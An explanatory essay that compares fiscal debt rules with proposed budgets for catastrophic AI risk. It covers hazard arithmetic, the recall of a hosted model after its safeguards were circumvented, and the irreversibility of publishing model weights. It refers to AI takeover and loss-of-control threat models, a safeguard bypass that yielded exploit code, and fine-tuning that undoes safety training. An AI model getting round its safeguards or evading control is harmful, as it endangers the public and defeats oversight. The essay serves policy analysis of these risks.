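# Where the comparison between fiscal rules and catastrophic AI risk budgets breaks down

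## What are fiscal rules and AI risk budgets, and why compare them?

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. A risk budget would similarly cap the total probability of catastrophe that one developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, or all such developers together, may incur over a stated period. More than a hundred countries have fiscal rules, and economists have studied for decades how governments keep, bend and break them. Nobody yet operates a risk budget for AI. But some researchers who propose limits on AI risk use the language of public finance, describing an allowance that developers spend and must not exceed, which raises the question of how much of the experience with fiscal rules applies to AI.

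### Deficits, debt and the rules that limit them

A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it collects. It borrows the difference, which adds to its debt. Economists usually divide the debt by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year, because a large economy can carry more debt than a small one. The result is called the debt ratio. Minarik (2024), in *Fiscal Risks, Fiscal Sustainability and Rethinking Fiscal Rules*, reports that the combined ratio for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from 71.9 percent in 2007 to 126.8 percent in 2020. Twenty percentage points of that increase came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

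Governments are tempted to overspend because higher spending or lower taxes please voters at once, while the interest and repayments come later, often under a different government. Some of the cost falls on people who had no say. Large deficits can reduce domestically financed investment and so lower future incomes, as Minarik points out, and heavy borrowing by rich countries draws capital away from poor ones.

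Governments use fiscal rules to bind themselves before they are tempted to overspend. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) write in *Fiscal Rules Dataset* that the rules usually aim to correct distorted incentives and contain pressure to overspend, "particularly in good times". They sort the rules into four types, which limit the budget balance, debt, expenditure or revenue. Only five countries had fiscal rules in 1990, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) magazine *Finance & Development* (2012). The number rose sharply in the following years as members of the European Union ratified the Maastricht Treaty, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, and by the end of 2024 it had passed 120.

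A bare number restrains nobody. A working rule has five parts:

- The limit itself. The European Union's are the best known: 3 percent of GDP for the deficit and 60 percent for debt.
- Measurement. EU governments report their deficits and debts twice a year to Eurostat, the Union's statistical office.
- Correction, meaning a procedure for getting back under the limit. Under Switzerland's "debt brake", overspending goes into a special account, and later budgets have to make up the shortfall.
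- Exception, usually through an escape clause, which suspends the limit in defined emergencies. The EU activated its clause in March 2020 so that members could spend freely against the pandemic.
- Enforcement. The United States shows what happens when this part is weak: Congress adopted budget rules in 1990 that helped to improve the public finances, then waived them repeatedly from 2001 and let them expire at the end of 2002.

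Governments have adopted some of these parts more widely than others. The IMF (2025) found that by 2024 two-thirds of fiscal rules had escape clauses, while only about one-third of countries had correction mechanisms. Almost half of the countries with rules also have a fiscal council, an independent budget watchdog, but in Australia, Canada and the United States the council has no mandate to check compliance with the rule.

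A deficit limit caps how much a government can add to its debt each year, while a debt limit caps the total. A government can stay within its deficit limit every year while its debt keeps growing.

### Hazard, risk ceilings and risk budgets

Work on AI risk has a similar pair of quantities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) borrows a method from the economics of environmental disasters to model an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It treats the danger as a hazard, which is the monthly probability that the catastrophe happens at a given moment, provided it has not already happened. Hazard can come from keeping an AI model in use or from advancing to a more capable one, and Gan counts it the same way in both cases.

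Hazard added up over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. Probabilities don't add in the same way, because a catastrophe can only strike in a month that the world has reached intact. If the chance of getting through one month is 1 minus the hazard, the chance of getting through many months is the product of all those terms, and for small hazards that product is very close to e^(−H). So the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

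1 − e^(−H).

Gan gives the example of a year in which the hazard stays at 0.01 a month. Twelve such months add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The correction is small enough to ignore at this level but not at higher ones. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent.

A risk ceiling caps the hazard at each moment, while a risk budget caps the total over a period. A developer that stays exactly at a ceiling of 0.01 a month for ten years complies throughout but accumulates a hazard of 1.2, which means a 70 percent probability of catastrophe. A developer with a budget of 11 percent for the year could use all of it in January. The ceiling corresponds to a deficit limit and the budget to a debt limit, at least in how the amounts add up.

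### The proposals

The word "budget" comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, defined as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It suggests that once the tolerance is expressed as a number, developers can treat it as a risk "budget" and "spend" it across the capabilities they want to build. For instance, a model that is better at programming is also more useful for cyberattacks, so a company that wants to build one might assign more of its budget to cyberattack risk, leaving less for other risks.

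Campos and colleagues make the tolerance usable from day to day by tying it to things a company can measure. Each level of capability requires a level of safeguards that keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. Any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determine the third. In their invented example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, would need a specified grade of security to keep the annual chance of a cyber incident causing $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. They concede that such links are hard to draw with current methods.

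AI risk budgets set their tolerances per year, which makes them looser than the word "budget" suggests. A developer that uses too much of its allowance in March has less for the rest of the year, like a household that overspends, but the allowance renews every January. A tolerance of 1 percent a year, fully used for twenty years, gives a cumulative risk of catastrophe of about 18 percent.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting AI development, gave a more specific figure in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals. Three of its four options restrict what companies do with their computing power or models: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a rule that companies may use only older models to automate AI research. The fourth limits risk directly. As an example, the group suggests that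 each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment) per month. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would be the official figure.

The post gives the inputs behind the 1 percent and the result, but not the calculation. According to the post, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the risk limit in place, the chance falls to about 40 percent, and three companies are at the frontier. A probability of 40 percent means a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.60), which is 0.51. Dividing this by three companies and then by 18 months gives each company about 0.95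 percent a month, which is presumably the "roughly 1%" in the post.

The problem with using 18 months is that the stretch takes that long at full speed, while the limit is meant to slow things down when they are dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States has about a year of slack before China would catch up, so Gan allows 30 months (18 plus 12). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also reaches 40 percent through a 12-month pause. Spread over 30 months, the same 0.51 leaves each company only about 0.57 percent a month.

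| Total probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Per company per month, 18 months | Per company per month, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (full speed) | 1.39 | 2.57% | – |
| 40% (with the risk limit) | 0.51 | 0.95% | 0.57% |
| 10% (with the limit, lower starting risk) | 0.11 | 0.20% | 0.12% |

The last row starts from a lower risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also works through a case where full speed carries a 25 percent risk. In that case, the same proportional cut in hazard brings the total risk down to 10 percent, and the monthly allowance is about a fifth of the headline number.

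If three companies each average a 1 percent risk per month for 30 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.90 and the probability of catastrophe is 59 percent, well above the 40 percent that the limit was meant to produce. Four frontier companies with the same monthly average would reach 51 percent in just 18 months. The AI Futures Project offers its figures "for the sake of example", so they support only limited conclusions, and it adds that the monthly maximum would have to be above the average because the early months are probably safer than the late ones. Still, a monthly ceiling per company does not limit the total risk unless someone also fixes the number of companies and the number of months.

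The two proposals also differ on where the number should come from. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through a democratic process, based on what society will accept. They cite aviation, where the US regulator tolerates less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project starts from what the United States could achieve on its own while staying ahead of China, so its threshold of 1 percent a month is a guess at what is feasible, and nobody has argued that it is an acceptable amount of risk. The project mentions the same aviation standard and calls its own threshold "enormously high" by comparison. Converted to hours, the threshold is nearly 14,000 times the aviation figure, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash.

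### What laws and companies use instead

As of late 2026, no law or major developer's policy appears to set a numerical cap on the probability of catastrophe. Most policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe something a model might become able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that companies had published.

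The law mostly follows the companies' approach. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, with estimates of risk as an optional addition. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write and publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. A company that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation.

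Several policies specify a severity of harm but not the probability of it that the company would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies against 65 criteria and found none that stated its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. For example, xAI specified a level of harm from misuse (more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) and OpenAI specified a higher one, but neither gave an acceptable probability. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of several kinds of harm. However, its test for releasing a model is whether the risk left after safeguards is within "acceptable levels", which it does not define numerically.

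Anthropic relies mostly on argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all developers in the industry make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause or enable various catastrophes, and the company commits itself to explaining why the benefits of its own models justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) describes its periodic Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". But according to METR's (2026) outside review, the February 2026 report concluded that the risk from one major danger, AI that automates research and development, is "very low". People can dispute a verbal rating like this, but it is much harder to add it to another company's rating and compare the sum with a limit.

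Capability thresholds have the same weakness as a substitute for a budget, because they apply to one model at a time and don't add up risk across models or over time. Ten models just below a threshold pass as easily as one, and a model in use for three years passes as easily as one in use for three weeks. Many developers also judge marginal risk, the danger their model adds to a baseline such as the models already on the market. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such baselines shift, so total risk can rise across the industry undetected. A finance minister who justified every deficit by comparing it with neighbouring countries' deficits would have the same problem.

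### Why the comparison is attractive, and where it may fail

The incentives look very alike. Politicians don't personally repay the national debt. Similarly, a developer that releases a stronger model sooner gets the revenue and the lead over its rivals right away, but if the model contributes to a catastrophe, the harm comes later and falls mostly on people who own no shares in the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers the possibility that such a disaster would bankrupt the developer, in which case a court couldn't make it pay for all the damage.

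In both settings, a party that restrains itself alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. Each member of a currency union gains from its own borrowing, while some of the risk falls on the others. In 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to bring the risk of its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It gives a similar reason, that if one developer paused and the rest went on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

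The best argument for having a number at all is probably that it guards against drift. The 3 percent of GDP limit on deficits is useful because everyone can see when a government has exceeded it, even though hardly anyone believes that a deficit of 2.9 percent is safe and one of 3.1 percent ruinous. Campos and colleagues fear that without a defined tolerance, AI risk will keep rising as models improve, with safeguards falling further behind each time. Stelling and colleagues want an explicit tolerance partly because it makes any later weakening of standards visible.

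All of this concerns the reasons for wanting a limit. Whether a limit on risk would work like a limit on debt depends on other features of debt, and AI risk may lack some or all of them:

- A government that has borrowed too much can run surpluses and bring its debt down. It isn't obvious what a developer could do to bring down a risk it has already taken.
- A debt ratio a few points over the limit usually costs some extra interest. Going over a risk limit raises the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, an outcome such as extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, after which society cannot return to its earlier course.
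- Correction plans and fines come after a breach, so they assume that the government, the rule and the people who enforce it are all still there.
- Escape clauses make sense for debt because a government can borrow in the emergency and repay when it is over. Without repayment, an exception to a risk limit may simply be a higher limit.
- Statisticians can count most of what a government owes. Assessors would have to estimate hazard, and they may disagree widely.
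- Investors charge a government more, or stop lending, as its debt becomes riskier. It's unclear whether anyone puts similar pressure on an AI developer whose models become more dangerous.

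## Can risk already taken be paid back?

A government that has gone over its debt limit can get back under it by collecting more than it spends, and economists can work out how large the surplus must be and how long it must last. A developer that has gone over a risk budget can take less risk from then on, but it can't take less than zero, which limits how much of the excess it can make up.

### Paying down debt

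The debt ratio moves from one year to the next according to a standard equation:

d(t) = d(t−1) × (1 + r)/(1 + g) − s(t)

Here d(t) is debt as a share of GDP at the end of year t, and d(t−1) is the same ratio a year earlier. The interest rate on the debt is r and the growth rate of GDP is g, both adjusted for inflation. The primary surplus, s(t), is government revenue minus all spending except interest, also as a share of GDP. A negative s(t) is a primary deficit.

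CORE Econ's *Public debt*, part of a free economics curriculum, derives an equivalent equation. Over a year, interest multiplies last year's debt by (1 + r), and the primary surplus then reduces it. GDP grows by a factor of (1 + g) over the same year, so last year's debt-to-GDP ratio is multiplied by (1 + r)/(1 + g) before the surplus is subtracted. Governments set s through taxes and spending, but they have much less control over g or over r, which depends on what investors demand.

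Suppose the limit is 60 percent of GDP and debt has reached 63 percent. If r equals g, the fraction is one and only the surplus changes the ratio. An annual surplus of 0.5 percent of GDP lowers the ratio to 62.5 percent after one year and 60 percent after six. The government then owes the same share of GDP as one that stayed at the limit, although its taxpayers have had six years of tighter budgets.

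Repayment is harder when the interest rate exceeds the growth rate. With interest at 3 percent and growth at 1 percent, a debt of 63 percent of GDP grows by about 1.2 points a year even without new borrowing, and returning to 60 percent in six years takes an annual surplus of about 1.7 percent of GDP. If the two rates are swapped, the ratio falls below 60 percent in the third year with no surplus. *A Guide and Tool for Projecting Public Debt and Fiscal Adjustment Paths* (Acosta-Ormaechea and Martinez, 2021) presents an IMF spreadsheet that does this calculation for any debt target and number of years, using ten economic variables. A finance ministry can therefore calculate a date for its return to the limit, though that date may turn out to be wrong.

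### Survival has no surplus

As with months, the chance of getting through several years is the product of the chances for each one:

(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

Here p1 is the probability of catastrophe in year one, p2 is the probability in year two if the world has got through year one, and so on. A probability can't be negative, so no term in the product (1 − p1)(1 − p2)... can be larger than one, and even a perfectly safe year leaves the product unchanged. Cumulative hazard is a sum of monthly amounts that are never below zero, so it too can stop rising but can't fall.

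Suppose a plan allows 1 percent risk a year for five years. The chance of survival is 0.99^5, or 95.1 percent, so the total risk is 4.9 percent. If the developer takes 3 percent in year one, the chance of surviving the other four years must be 0.951/0.97, or about 98 percent, to keep the total at 4.9 percent. That allows about 0.49 percent risk a year. If the developer takes 6 percent in year one, the total exceeds the budget even if the other four years carry no risk.

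| Risk in year one | Risk in each of years two to five | Five-year total, calculated at the start | Risk still ahead after surviving year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 1% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 0.49% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0% | 6.0% | 0% |

In the third row, later restraint brings the total risk back to the planned level, but it doesn't undo the extra risk taken in year one. If 10,000 worlds each followed the original plan, about 100 would suffer the catastrophe in year one and 390 in the four years after that. With the overshoot and the correction, 300 would suffer it in year one and 190 later, so the total is 490 in both cases. But the extra 200 worlds lost in year one get no benefit from the later restraint, which only protects worlds that survived that year.

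A developer that cuts its later risk is like a government that borrows less than planned. The government still has all its old debt, which falls in absolute terms only if it starts running an overall surplus. A developer has no equivalent of a surplus. It can only cut later risk, and it loses even that option once a single year has used up the whole five-year budget.

### Why keep an account of a risk that did no harm?

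The last column of the table shows that if both developers go on taking 1 percent a year, the one that took 3 percent in year one faces the same 3.9 percent afterwards as the one that took 1 percent. This is awkward for anyone who wants to keep a risk budget. Nobody was hurt and there is no creditor to repay, so it's unclear why the developer that took more risk in year one should now have to be more careful than the other.

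In Russian roulette, someone who has survived one pull of the trigger faces the same odds on the next, after a fresh spin of the cylinder, as someone who has never played. If the first pull was worth the risk, the second may be too, and subtracting the first from a lifetime allowance seems to punish the player for a danger that is over. Carbon budgets don't have this problem, because the carbon dioxide emitted under a used permit stays in the atmosphere, whereas a risk that has passed harmlessly may leave nothing behind.

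Part of the objection concerns an arithmetic error that is easy to fix. In Russian roulette, the risks of six pulls at one in six each add up to 100 percent, but the player has a 33 percent chance of surviving all six. Subtracting raw probabilities from a risk budget therefore counts later risks too heavily. Cumulative hazard avoids this error, because each pull counts as −ln(5/6), or 0.18, and six pulls give a 67 percent probability of death however they are grouped. Correcting the arithmetic doesn't answer the deeper objection that the risk has already been taken.

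One reply is that someone promised to limit the total risk. If the public accepts a 4.9 percent risk over five years, but the allowance resets after every year without a catastrophe, a developer can take a 4.9 percent risk in each of the five years, for a total of 22 percent. A budget therefore has to include a record of the risk a developer has already taken. A defender of the objection can still say that the promise was a poor one, and that a ceiling on risk at each moment would have been better because it requires no such record. The answer depends on why the public chose 4.9 percent, and whether it meant that figure as the most it would accept for the whole programme.

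The argument from incentives is stronger, because it works even if nobody promised anything about the total. Suppose past risk stops counting against the budget once the world has survived it. A developer that takes 3 percent instead of 1 then keeps whatever it gained from the extra risk and faces no penalty. If the gamble goes wrong, there may be nobody left to penalize it. If past risk still counts, the same developer loses about half its allowance for the next four years, and knows this beforehand. Fines could also deter it, but a smaller allowance also directly reduces future danger. However, a developer that has used up its budget has no allowance left to lose, so the total loss of allowance is the same whether it took 5 percent or 50.

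Past behaviour is also evidence about future risk. Suppose assessors think a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a risk of 1 percent a year, or careless, with a risk of 10 percent. Their average estimate is 5.5 percent. A year without catastrophe lowers it only to 5.3 percent, since careless developers usually get through a year without one too. Now suppose they learn that the developer skipped a required safety test, and that careless developers do this nine times as often as careful ones. Their estimate rises to about 9 percent, and the year without catastrophe barely changes it. This is a good reason to record how a developer behaved, but not to make the developer offset a quantity of past risk.

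The objection is therefore right that a survived risk is not a debt. But an account of past risk is still useful, as penalty points on a driving licence are. The points discourage drivers from speeding again and help the authorities decide who should stop driving, even though last year's speeding no longer endangers anyone.

### Danger that past decisions leave behind

All of this assumes that the risk is over. A developer that released a model last year may have got through the year safely, but if the model is still in use, that release also contributes to next year's risk. Unlike risk that has passed, this remaining risk is something someone may still be able to reduce.

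Gan separates two sources of hazard, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Keeping a model in use creates state hazard, which builds up month by month. Advancing to a more capable model creates step hazard, which depends on how far the developer advances and not on how fast. In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the state hazard per month, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

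Once a developer has taken a step, the step hazard is over, but state hazard continues and can be large. In Gan's scenario for full-speed development, the two are equal throughout and together reach 1.20 a month by the end. Stopping then would remove only the step hazard, leaving 0.60 a month, or roughly a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous real models are, but they show why halting development doesn't remove the risk that development has already created.

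Safety research can reduce that exposure. If the developer in the scenario waits for a year at the start and keeps up its usual research, the wait adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early model is not very dangerous. The knowledge gained cuts all later hazard by almost two-thirds, but it does not reduce hazard from earlier months. Capability in Gan's model never goes down, so the model leaves out the more direct remedy of taking a dangerous system out of use.

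Anthropic had to do this in June 2026. On June 9, it had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

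On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

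The episode shows that a company can quickly withdraw a model it hosts, even one with a huge number of users, and bring it back with better safeguards. The episode is much weaker evidence that the withdrawal prevented any serious harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it objected to the recall at the time. The withdrawal also could not undo what users had done in the first three days. If someone had used Fable 5 on June 10 to find a way into a company's network, they would still have known that way in on June 13.

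Anthropic could withdraw the models because its customers had never held the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that there is no way to recall every copy once the weights are available for download, since people may have stored them locally or put them on other sites. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can always publish a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes model weights.

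Safeguards are also harder to improve after a model's weights are published. A company that hosts a model can fix it for all users at once, but users of published weights have to choose to install the fix. People who want the unsafe version can keep it or make a new one. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that one skilled team can then share the altered model with people who could not have made it. If a developer discovers after release that its model was too dangerous to publish, the framework leaves it with "ecosystem-level responses", meaning defences outside the model.

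Those defences can still reduce the exposure. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and network operators can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. Open models also help defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own machines. The danger from a published model can therefore fall even though every copy remains. It can also rise as people find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools and information. Tse and colleagues limit their argument to misuse and accidents because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely.

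A risk budget should count a hosted model differently from one whose weights are published. Suppose a model creates a hazard of 0.002 a month. If the developer hosts it for six months and then withdraws it, the cumulative hazard is 0.012, or a risk of about 1.2 percent. If the developer publishes the weights and the hazard stays the same for ten years, the risk is 21 percent. If outside defences halve the hazard at the end of every second year, the ten-year risk is about 9 percent. The developer can count a hosted model against its budget month by month, but it should count all of a published model's expected future hazard on the day of release, because it can't reverse the decision after that.

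Governments have a similar problem with loan guarantees, which cost nothing until a borrower defaults. Acosta-Ormaechea and Martinez leave guarantees out of debt until someone calls on them, though their spreadsheet lets users include them because some countries do. A risk budget that recorded only past hazard would likewise leave out a newly published model on the day its future danger was greatest.

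Developers can keep the option of withdrawal for longer by releasing a model in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Z.AI did something similar with its model GLM-5.3, which it first gave to vetted security partners and then offered more widely through its own servers. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, as Tse and colleagues describe.

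### How far "debt can be repaid, risk cannot" is true

Governments can repay debt in principle, but they often fail to. The IMF's *Coming Down to Earth* (2023) cites research finding that attempts to cut deficits achieve their aims, such as lasting debt reduction, between 21 and 65 percent of the time. *Fiscal Consolidation and Public Debt* finds that such attempts have little effect on debt ratios on average, but work better when the economy is growing strongly. Large surpluses are also hard to sustain. Eichengreen and Panizza's *A Surplus of Ambition* finds, in a large sample, only three cases of a country running primary surpluses of at least 5 percent of GDP for ten years.

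Countries have other ways to shrink their debt. Bernardini, Cottarelli and colleagues identify 30 large reductions in rich countries' debt ratios since the Second World War. Budget surpluses account for many of the later ones. Soon after the war, unexpected inflation caused much of the reduction. In the following decades, growth, moderate inflation and regulations that kept interest rates low all helped. Greece restructured its debt in 2011–12, and its creditors took a loss. None of these methods has a counterpart for risk that a developer has already taken. Inflation and restructuring make someone else bear the cost of an old debt, and a past risk leaves nothing to pass on.

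The slogan also compares the wrong things. Debt is a stock, and the government pays interest on it for as long as it is outstanding. The closest equivalent in AI is outstanding exposure, the stock of models that create hazard for as long as people can use them. A developer can reduce this stock by withdrawing a model it hosts or making it safer. It can't withdraw published weights, which are more like a bond that the government has no right to buy back, although outside defences can reduce the hazard they create. Risk already taken corresponds to interest already paid, which a later surplus doesn't recover either.

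The claim that risk cannot be repaid is strictly true only of past hazard. A developer can still reduce future hazard from models it controls, and although nobody can recall published weights, the danger from them can still be reduced. A debt limit applies to what a government owes now, which it can bring down. A risk budget includes hazard from months that are already over, so it is more like a cap on the total interest a government may pay over a period.

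## How much worse is an overshoot of risk than an overshoot of debt?

A small overshoot of debt usually does little harm, but in the worst cases the government defaults, and some of the people hurt never recover. An overshoot of risk usually has no visible effect, though occasionally everything is lost. The two still need to be compared with care, because fiscal harm can be permanent too, and because holding AI back also leads to deaths if AI could have prevented them.

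### What too much debt costs

A country with debt of 63 percent of GDP, a limit of 60 percent and an interest rate of 4 percent would pay 0.12 percent of GDP a year in interest on the extra three points. Investors may also charge more on the rest of its debt. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that each extra point on the debt ratio raises interest rates by about 0.02 percentage points, which here would add 0.04 percent of GDP a year once the government had refinanced all its debt. The overshoot would therefore cost roughly 0.16 percent of GDP a year until the government ran it down, but the government would have had the borrowed money to spend.

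The costs rise steeply if investors start to doubt that the government will pay. It may then have to cut spending and raise taxes during a recession, and if that fails it defaults, either missing payments or making its creditors accept less than it promised. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) covers 327 debt restructurings in 205 defaults since 1815. Creditors lost about 45 percent on average. Individual losses ranged from nothing to 100 percent, but the overall pattern has hardly changed in two centuries. The working-paper version adds that longer crises end in larger losses.

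Governments that default can generally borrow again. Catão and Mano (2015), in *To Pay the Piper*, describe research on emerging markets in which governments returning to the market paid up to 4 percentage points of extra interest on average, though this penalty almost disappeared within two years. Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults*, found that in 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010, larger losses for creditors were followed by higher borrowing costs and a longer wait to return to the market. Economists long put the median wait at three to seven years, but this is probably too high, because more detailed data suggest that investors seldom shut a government out completely.

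Greece had one of the worst recent debt crises. In March 2012 it exchanged about €200 billion of bonds for new ones worth much less. Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati (2013), in *The Greek Debt Restructuring*, put the creditors' loss at 59 to 65 percent, well above the historical average. Yet in April 2014 Greece sold a five-year bond at a yield of just under 5 percent. A second crisis shut it out of the bond market again in 2015, but it returned in 2017. It left its last rescue programme in 2018 and regained an investment-grade credit rating in 2023.

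### Some fiscal harm is permanent

The bondholders' losses were the smaller part of the damage. Greek output fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, and was still below its 2007 level in 2024. *The Permanent Effects of Fiscal Consolidations* (Fatás and Summers, 2018) found that the budget cuts European governments made after 2010 permanently lowered output and probably raised debt ratios. A lasting loss of output is plausible because people who are out of work for years lose skills, and firms that cancel an investment in a slump often don't come back to it.

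Austerity has also been linked to deaths. Branas and colleagues (2015) examined thirty years of monthly suicide figures in Greece and found a lasting increase of about 36 percent from June 2011, when the government announced new austerity measures. In England, Watkins and colleagues (2017) counted about 45,000 more deaths between 2010 and 2014 than earlier trends predicted, and linked them to tight spending on health and social care. The English figure is weak evidence of cause, since death rates also began falling more slowly in several other rich countries at around the same time. The timing in Greece is stronger evidence, although the country was also in a deep recession. Neither study gives a reliable death toll, but cuts on this scale very likely killed some people.

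Mistakes with debt can also do irreversible harm, including deaths. But after the Greek debt crisis, voters could change their government, creditors could write off debt, economists could work out what had gone wrong, and the eurozone could set up a permanent rescue fund. An unrecoverable AI catastrophe would leave nobody able to do any of this.

### An overshoot that usually looks like nothing

Suppose a developer with a limit of 1 percent a month takes a 2 percent risk of catastrophe in one month. In 98 cases out of 100 there is no catastrophe, and the month looks just like one in which the developer complied. Of the other two cases, one is a catastrophe that would have happened even at the limit, and the other is a catastrophe caused by the overshoot. There is no intermediate stage like the year in which interest payments start to strain a government's budget.

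We can roughly estimate the cost of the extra percentage point of risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). So if the catastrophe kills everyone, one extra point of risk has an expected cost of about 118 percent of a year's GDP. A country paying 0.16 percent of GDP a year for its excess debt would need more than 700 years to pay as much, ignoring discounting.

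I wouldn't lean on the exact ratio, and neither should a regulator.

The $10 million figure comes from how people trade money against small risks to their own lives, and the loss from everyone dying at once may not equal that figure multiplied by the population. The economist Danial Lashkari raises this point in a *Discussion* of Jones's paper. The calculation also leaves out future generations, which makes the cost too low, and counts everyone as dead, which makes the cost too high if people live on under AI control.

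### Catastrophes that leave room to recover

Some of what laws call catastrophic is recoverable. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model acts in one of several ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The Camp Fire, which burned down the Californian town of Paradise in 2018, exceeded both thresholds, with 85 deaths and many billions of dollars in damage, and California recovered from it. The definition has no upper limit, so it covers everything from 51 serious injuries to human extinction.

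Much of the experience with debt still applies to the smaller disasters. Survivors can claim compensation, investigators can find the cause, and the government can tighten the rules.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) models whether faster science is worth the danger from engineered viruses, and its answer depends heavily on this distinction. If civilization is certain to survive, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 percent of the population a year, or roughly 12 million people today. If the disaster might end civilization, the answer depends on whose forecasts one believes. Specialists' estimates of the yearly extinction risk were 140 times those of people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. On the specialists' figures, one version of the model favours not speeding up science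 if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy's subject is biotechnology, but the same split would arise for AI.

A risk budget should therefore set separate limits for harms of different severity. Under a single 1 percent limit for "catastrophe", a developer could cut its risk of billion-dollar cyberattacks by half a percentage point and add half a percentage point of extinction risk without changing its total.

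### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers from 1974 explain why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. They showed that if more information will arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this option value. Henry independently reached a similar result for investment decisions.

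Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Over a two-year period, each year that the weights are available brings a benefit of 10. There is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing the weights at any point causes a loss of 80.

| Choice | Model is safe (80%) | Model is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
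| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 10 | −70 | −6 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, find out, publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |

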